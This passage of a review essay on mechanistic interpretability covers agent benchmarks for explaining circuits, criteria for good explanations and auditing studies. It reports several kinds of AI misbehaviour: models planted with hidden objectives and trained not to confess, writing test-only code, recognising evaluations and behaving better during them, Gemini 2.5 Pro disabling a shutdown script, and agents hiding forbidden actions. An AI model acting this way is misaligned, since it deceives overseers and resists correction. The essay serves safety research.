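| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
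| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because tagging every head as an aggregator and every MLP layer as a mapper, without running anything, would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%).

The task descriptions are also weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit, because the agent can infer the task from the examples it sees of the model's inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the task about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did when running on the same model. But in four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model it was meant to study, and in another 12 it made no interventions.

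The component descriptions are the best of the three tests, and no model scored above 0.59 on them, even with half marks for partly correct answers. HyVE is cheap to run, costing between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit with the commercial models.

### Good guesses and weak tests

To find out where HyVE went wrong, human raters examined its work on 17 components. On a scale of 0 to 2, they scored how well each hypothesis followed from the observations and how well each validation plan tested the hypothesis.

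| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis follows from observations | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan tests the hypothesis | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The commercial models nearly always formed hypotheses that fit what they had seen, but they had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes such as arrays of the wrong shape. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were weaker. The sample is small, and the raters agreed much less about the plans than about the final descriptions.

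For the model that computes the running fraction of "x", the agent correctly proposed that the attention head averages the MLP layer's flags. It planned to test this by ablating the head and checking whether the fractions changed. That would show that the head matters, but not how it computes the fraction, so the test would miss an error the agent made about where the head attends. In one of its final descriptions, the agent wrongly said that the head attends mainly to positions with an "x", when it attends equally to all positions so far. Favouring the "x" positions would make the average too high, so this mistake breaks the explanation of how the two components work together.

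A hypothesis that fits the observations can still be wrong, and HyVE's tests seem to have caught only some of these errors. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation step, the average score for component descriptions fell by at most 0.07.

### Three heads that carry the same number

For a test on an ordinary language model, Khan and colleagues used a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, A + B + C. They wrote the answer key for its ten components themselves, after extensive interventions. Five heads carry the numbers to the last token, and one MLP layer helps compute the sum. The other four components look important but aren't. For instance, the model's last MLP layer has the correct answer among the five tokens it promotes most 57% of the time, yet removing the layer leaves accuracy at 99%.

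With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE described eight of the ten components correctly and two partly correctly. With GPT-5.4, it got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, but it got seven wrong on this circuit because it often treated a component that promotes the answer as the cause of the answer. One circuit is little evidence about which model is best, but the small compiled circuits may not reveal this mistake.

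Three of the heads carry the number C, and a researcher could easily miss the role of head 16.1:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 16.1 | No drop |
| 15.3 | 74.7% |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 41.4% |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | 12.1% |

Claude first proposed that head 16.1 was a main route for C. Switching it off had no effect, so Claude proposed instead that the head was a backup, and confirmed this by switching off all three heads together. The loop worked as intended here, and Claude found an interaction that no test of a single head could reveal.

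### What happens between the components

That discovery is notable because neither system is designed to study interactions. HyVE gives the model its earlier conclusions about other components, which probably helped Claude think of testing the three heads together. HyVE ends by writing a short account of how information flows through the circuit, but nobody scored that account, and the agent isn't required to test it. The benchmark couldn't have tested such accounts thoroughly anyway, because its circuits have fewer than two components on average. For the larger circuits, the original programs show which component reads from which, so researchers could grade claims about connections as well as roles.

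The other agent's report on head 9.9 describes the head as finding the person who isn't performing the action and promoting that person's name. This accurately describes what the head attends to and outputs, but it leaves out the S-inhibition heads. In the hand-read circuit, those heads rule out the repeated name, and their signal causes head 9.9 to attend to the right person. The agent credited one head with a result that depends on several, and grouping the finished descriptions can't restore the missing connection. Its patching tool measured only the effect on the model's final output, so the agent couldn't easily isolate what one head passes to another. It didn't have path patching, which Wang and colleagues designed for this purpose.

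### Newer agents, September to November 2026

Agents became much more capable in the second half of the year, but most of the new evidence comes from related tasks. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the one feature, out of 131,072 in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, that best represents a given concept. The agents were nearly as good as experts at finding features that fire on the right texts (a top score of 92.9, compared with 98.9 for experts). They did much worse at finding features that make the model write about the concept (31.5, compared with 57.8). As with HyVE, noticing a pattern was easier than establishing what a component does. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

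Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, tested interactions more directly. They planted two or three faults in each of 42 trained networks so that repairing any single fault recovered less than 20% of the lost performance. Agents had 25 minutes to restore the network by editing its weights. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, and no other model recovered more than 49%.

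Most models found a fault in at least two thirds of their attempts, under a loose definition that counts editing or naming a faulty part. The agents often made a correct repair and then undid it, and in 85% of these cases the repair hadn't yet improved the score. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both repaired the first fault in one text classifier. Claude undid the repair because the score didn't change, while Astra kept it because the repaired layers now looked like healthy ones, and went on to find the second fault.

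Anyone explaining a circuit with backup heads faces the same difficulty. With more time (two hours), Gemini 4 Neon's average recovery on nine of the problems rose from 25% to 83%. Agents that explain circuits might also benefit from more than HyVE's three attempts per component, though an agent can repair a network without explaining it correctly.

Success on networks built from known rules may also not predict success on trained ones. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved all 448 problems whose answers followed from the weights alone. It solved 514 of the 742 problems whose answers also depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra couldn't see. The failures they analysed came from false assumptions that Astra hadn't checked.

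Better tools for looking inside models haven't clearly helped agents so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a test in which agents did not clearly benefit from activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

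## How researchers and inspectors judge explanations, 2024 to 2026

When researchers build a circuit from a known program, they know which explanation of it is right, but for ordinary models they usually have to choose between candidates. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two research groups that explained how a model performs the same algorithmic task. Both explanations seemed valid, but the mechanisms they described contradict each other. Tests of faithfulness can leave such a conflict unresolved, so researchers need other reasons to prefer one explanation. Inspectors judge an explanation more practically, by whether it helps them find out what a model will do.

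### Valid explanations and good ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation:

- **Model-level.** It is about the network itself and not about other parts of the system, such as the procedure that picks a word from the model's scores.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the model.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It traces a continuous chain of causes, step by step, up to the behaviour.
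- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

A list of the heads in a circuit doesn't qualify as an explanation because it gives no steps. A label such as "fires on full stops" doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't connect the neuron to any behaviour.

More than one explanation can meet all four conditions. To help researchers choose, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collected properties from the philosophy of science that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They call them explanatory virtues. The main ones are:

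| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The existing data are probable if the explanation is right |
| Precision | The explanation rules out many results that might have occurred |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for several observations together |
| Simplicity | It has few parts or a short description |
| Fruitfulness | It succeeds on new data or helps with a new task |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes to it make it worse |
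| Lawfulness | It draws on general principles about neural networks |

They define most of these mathematically. For observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an explanation $E$, co-explanation is

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose an explanation gives each of two experimental results a probability of 0.5. If it treats them as independent, the probability of both is 0.25. If it traces both to one mechanism, so that they must occur together, the probability of both is 0.5. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 2, and the explanation gets credit for connecting the results.

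An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. Someone could rescue a failed claim about a head by adding "except after a comma", but the exception has to improve the fit by more than it adds in complexity.

These formulas are hard to apply because most circuit explanations are in English and don't assign probabilities to results, and because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure complexity. For example, replacing a dictionary of 4,096 features with one of 32,768 may not increase complexity as measured by the number of active features. Measuring by description length penalizes the larger dictionary, since identifying one active feature takes 15 bits instead of 12. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring sparse autoencoders by description length discourages unnecessary splitting of features and gives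 researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. They think researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, much as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without deciding which is the true level.

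### One behaviour, described as a list and as a circuit

These standards favour explanations of how components affect each other over lists of what each one does. For the indirect-object task, a list would include what each head attends to and what it writes. A circuit account adds that the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name, which makes the name mover heads attend to the other name.

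| Standard | Component list | Circuit account |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Separate facts about heads | Runs from the repeated name to the answer |
| Falsifiability | Predicts what each head does | Also predicts how changing one group affects another |
| Being hard to vary | One entry can change without affecting the rest | A different role for the S-inhibition heads would leave the name movers' choice unexplained |
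| Simplicity | Shorter | Longer, because it includes connections |
| Fruitfulness | Descriptions may be reusable in other circuits | Predicted errors when the right name also occurs twice |
| Lawfulness | No general principle | Little, apart from the reuse of induction heads |

The circuit account is longer than a list of what each head does, but its extra claims are worth having because they led to predictions that held up. For example, Wang and colleagues' formula for the logit difference depends on the signals that the S-inhibition heads pass on, so they could not have derived it from such a list.

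*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels to describe the difference between listing a circuit's components and explaining the circuit. A cash register's computation is addition. Its algorithm might be to add the last digits and carry, and its implementation might be gears or silicon. For subject–verb agreement, a set of neurons that encode whether the subject is plural belongs to the implementation, while "find the subject, work out its number, then choose the verb" is an algorithm. A component list can stop at the implementation, but a good circuit explanation connects the implementation to the algorithm.

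Circuit explanations do less well on the broader virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise circuit research for treating each circuit separately, even when related tasks share components, and for having few principles that predict which circuits a network will contain. They compare cataloguing features to naming every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. A catalogue of unconnected circuits would have a similar problem.

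### Turning an explanation into a proof

Compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, give researchers a way to measure how much an explanation helps. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, researchers use the explanation to write a program, called a verifier, that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the verifier $V$ has to satisfy

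$$V(\theta, E) \le \text{average accuracy of the model on the task}$$

A better explanation should allow a tighter bound (closer to the true accuracy) or a more compact proof (one that takes less computation). A wrong explanation can make the proof fail or the bound too low to be useful, but it can't make a valid proof guarantee more accuracy than the model has.

For example, suppose the model that computes the running fraction of "x" reads strings of eight letters from an alphabet of ten (these numbers are invented). Running it on all 100 million such strings would prove its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works.

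The circuit explanation allows a much shorter proof:

1. Check the MLP layer's flag for each letter at each position. This takes 80 checks. Suppose every flag is within 0.01 of its right value.
2. Check that the attention head spreads its attention evenly. Its score depends on pairs of letters and positions, so this takes at most 80 × 80 = 6,400 checks. Suppose uneven attention can change the output by at most 0.02.
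3. Add the two errors. The output is within 0.03 of the right fraction on every string.

At any one position, the possible fractions are at least 1/8, or 0.125, apart. An error of 0.03 can't make a wrong fraction the nearest one, so fewer than 6,500 checks guarantee perfect accuracy. (This assumes that no other component affects the result. Otherwise the proof has to limit those effects too.)

Without the connection between the parts, steps 1 and 2 would give no information about the output. The attention checks would also reveal the mistake Khan and colleagues' agent made about where the head attends.

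In larger models, many small effects that an explanation leaves out can add up in the worst case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a gold standard, but nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models whose features are in superposition.

### How much behaviour to explain

Outside small models, researchers have to accept incomplete explanations, but they disagree about how incomplete an explanation can be. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier online dialogue, uses the example of head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, a negative name mover in the indirect-object circuit. On ordinary text, the head mostly lowers the logit of a word that the model would otherwise repeat. Restricting the head to this behavior preserved 77% of its effect on the model's predictions, but restricting it to a more specific description preserved only 30 to 40%.

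One participant thought an explanation of a whole large model would need to score about 99% on a scale where a model that uses only the simplest word statistics scores 0% and GPT-4 scores 100%. The participant roughly estimated that GPT-3.5 would score about 98%, so an explanation that scores 90% could leave out everything GPT-4 can do that GPT-3.5 can't, including any new dangers. Another participant replied that most of the safety-relevant difference comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets the answer right and GPT-3.5 doesn't. If so, a good explanation of those places could be useful even with a low overall score.

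In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended a lower standard. He thought that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help with safety, as long as other techniques covered the rest.

### Looking for behaviour that researchers planted

Researchers can test whether explanations help an inspector by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone who doesn't know about it to find it. In an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and others ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. The test was easier than a real audit in one important way, because the data that researchers could search contained some obviously suspicious training documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate text search.

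Games like this need people who don't know the answer, so each person can play a given game only once. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that only passes the tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Combining these choices gave 56 models.

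The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in each condition it got one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
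| Forcing the opening words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the model to produce text outside its usual role as an assistant, using many varied inputs written by the helper. They don't look inside the model. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treated other people normally. When one of these tools made this model write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then tested how it treated such users. This exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. None of the tools that use the model's activations helped.

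The activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. On models trained with the other method, which explicitly penalises confessions, the tools lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped the auditor find a hidden bias against AI regulation. It found the bias in one of 16 runs without an extra tool and in eight with sparse autoencoders, where features related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. Methods that needed fewer resources helped more. Activation oracles, which describe activations in words, raised the number to 14, and two of the tools that use a helper model each raised it to 15.

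A tool can also find evidence that the auditing agent doesn't use. For a model that wrote code only to pass the tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming-contest problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents become more capable.

AuditBench didn't test circuits as a tool, so its results don't show whether they would have helped. Its SAE tool, for example, listed active features but didn't trace how they affected one another. The benchmark also had no human auditors, so it couldn't measure whether people find a circuit explanation more useful than a list of components. A user study would need to give people either a circuit explanation or a component list for the same behaviour and compare how quickly and accurately they predict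 what the model does.

A newer tool that describes activations in words did better on a different auditing benchmark. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to write the description and another to reconstruct the activation from it. Agents with this tool outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic also used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. These results support looking inside models, but they aren't evidence for circuits, because the explanations describe what a model represents at one point rather than how its components produce a behaviour.

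### Asking questions about an attribution graph

*Circuit Oracle*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests circuits on safety questions. Tan and colleagues let their agents follow the edges of an attribution graph and gave them other tools, such as one for changing a feature's activation. For each new task, a researcher writes instructions and picks tools, without training the agents further.

The agents did three tasks:

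- finding irrelevant features that influence a probe's answer
- extracting hidden knowledge from models fine-tuned to keep it secret, as in the word game Taboo
- changing activations to get past a model's refusal to help

On all three tasks, the system did about as well as or better than graph-free methods designed for each task. This is encouraging for a general tool, but it is weaker evidence that an inspector needs a graph. If a specialised method does equally well, the inspector can skip training transcoders and tracing features. Researchers can measure how much the graph contributes by giving the same agents the same tools with and without it.

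### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up its aim of reverse-engineering networks almost completely, in favour of working on problems that matter directly for safety.

Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct activations. It got better scores, but couldn't tell what an improvement was worth. Tests on practical tasks were more informative and mostly disappointing:

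- The team expected classifiers built from a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, because people could understand them. For the most part they didn't.
- The features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models.
- On detecting harmful intent in users' messages, they did worse than a simple baseline, as Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out.

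The team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering properties nobody thought to look for, such as whether a model recognises a person's name. Once researchers know which property they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset to study it. The team gave autoencoders lower priority because they weren't useful enough to justify the effort going into them.

Its main example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This repaired a safety test without explaining the whole computation. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

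Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a practical task that would show whether their work is useful, and try simple methods first. They took this approach to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutting down took priority, the model always complied. A circuit explanation would have added work without changing the answer.

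They don't reject circuits. They think a laboratory that already has transcoders and can easily make attribution graphs should use the graphs as a standard tool. They also accept successfully predicting the effect of an intervention as a useful task. This leaves room for explanatory research, provided someone tests the explanation.

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. The team now gives more attention to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it still does basic research.

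One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that investigators need to know why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators don't always have the means to look inside the model. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), outside investigators of a July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents worked from transcripts, and their report never mentions interpretability.

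Monitoring and investigation need different kinds of evidence. Monitoring has to be fast enough to run constantly, which favours simple detectors. An investigator who wants to know what caused one action has more time and may need to trace several steps. The priorities update therefore moves away from complete explanations, but there is still reason to explain particular circuits.

### The case for continuing, and the case for stopping

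Some people think the pragmatic approach will stop researchers from making important discoveries. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their work would change the world, and that asking for results within ten years discourages such work. The commenter was defending open-ended research in general and didn't claim that circuits are the right subject. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues concede that basic science may produce more of the rare, very important results, and they want some researchers to continue with it, but they think too many choose it because they enjoy it.

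*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the pragmatic approach requires methods that examine a model's insides to beat prompting on the same tasks, even though these methods require more resources. It argues that research that improves understanding without beating prompting then loses support. The essay also criticises natural-language autoencoders, because a user can't trace which part of an activation led to the description, and the description may be invented.

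This is a good reason to judge explanatory research partly by its predictions, but the explanations still need to be tested. In DeepMind's work with autoencoders, for example, other tests gave little support for treating a better reconstruction score as progress towards understanding.

Cammarata thinks researchers resorted to extracting learned features because they had misread the evidence for superposition. He argues that they can now return to the network's own neurons and circuits, using AI agents to run experiments on a large scale, and he considers the outlook far better than he had feared. If he is right, the poor results with learned features are evidence against sparse autoencoders more than against reverse engineering. Goodfire's studies of neurons give his view some support.

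Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the whole aim is mistaken. Their case rests on three main points.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should start with patterns across many neurons because AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the human mind. Meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without measuring every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour.

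Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. If someone could, a much smaller model should have been enough to produce that behaviour. A short explanation would also have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Critics list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. In one 2023 study, DeepMind spent months identifying the components behind a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those components explained the behaviour less well when the question format changed slightly.

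The argument about complexity doesn't rule out circuits. Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanism can have large parts, and that explaining it doesn't require treating the smallest parts as the most important. A supernode for "Texas", for example, groups many features. The compression argument is convincing against short explanations of a whole model, but much less convincing against short explanations of how the model handles a particular task. In OpenAI's weight-sparse models, researchers even used the bracket circuit to predict an unusual case, the failure on very long lists.

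The objection about the field's track record is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns are close to zero is out of date for work on model internals in general, because the successful audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came after their essay. But neither success depended on a full circuit explanation, and subtracting a direction from Sonnet's activations is close to the method Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

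### When a circuit is worth the effort

An inspector usually has a specific question and limited time, and needs an answer that others can check. A probe is often enough if the property can be defined in advance. For example, to find out whether a model represents that it is being tested, the inspector can train a classifier on labelled examples and measure its errors on new ones. Finding a circuit would take longer and might not give a more reliable answer.

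A probe can't show how the model uses the information. Nanda and colleagues give an example of why this matters. Suppose the direction that researchers subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 represented both awareness of tests and something related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it might then cause the misbehaviour instead of revealing what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test. They don't think this happened, but an inspector might have to rule it out, which requires tracing how the subtraction affects later components. A circuit is better suited to this than the direction alone.

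In an experiment from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions that each had two possible answers. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to features that detect harm, which combine with features related to refusal to reduce certain heads' attention to the right answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

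An inspector who only wants to recover the withheld answers can use that one feature. The circuit explanation matters if the inspector wants to know when the model will withhold answers again. It implies that the refusal feature should reduce attention to the right answer much less when the harm features are absent. This is testable, and a description of the refusal feature alone does not imply it. The tracing also led the researchers to the feature, although a direct search for features that restore accuracy might have found it too.

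Researchers have more reason than inspectors to want the circuit. A probe or a single feature may be enough to establish what a model represents, but an account of how it computes an answer needs the steps between the parts. A general account also has to work on many prompts and preferably in several models. An attribution graph for one prompt isn't general, even if every edge is right, but it may be all an inspector needs to explain why a model took one particular action.
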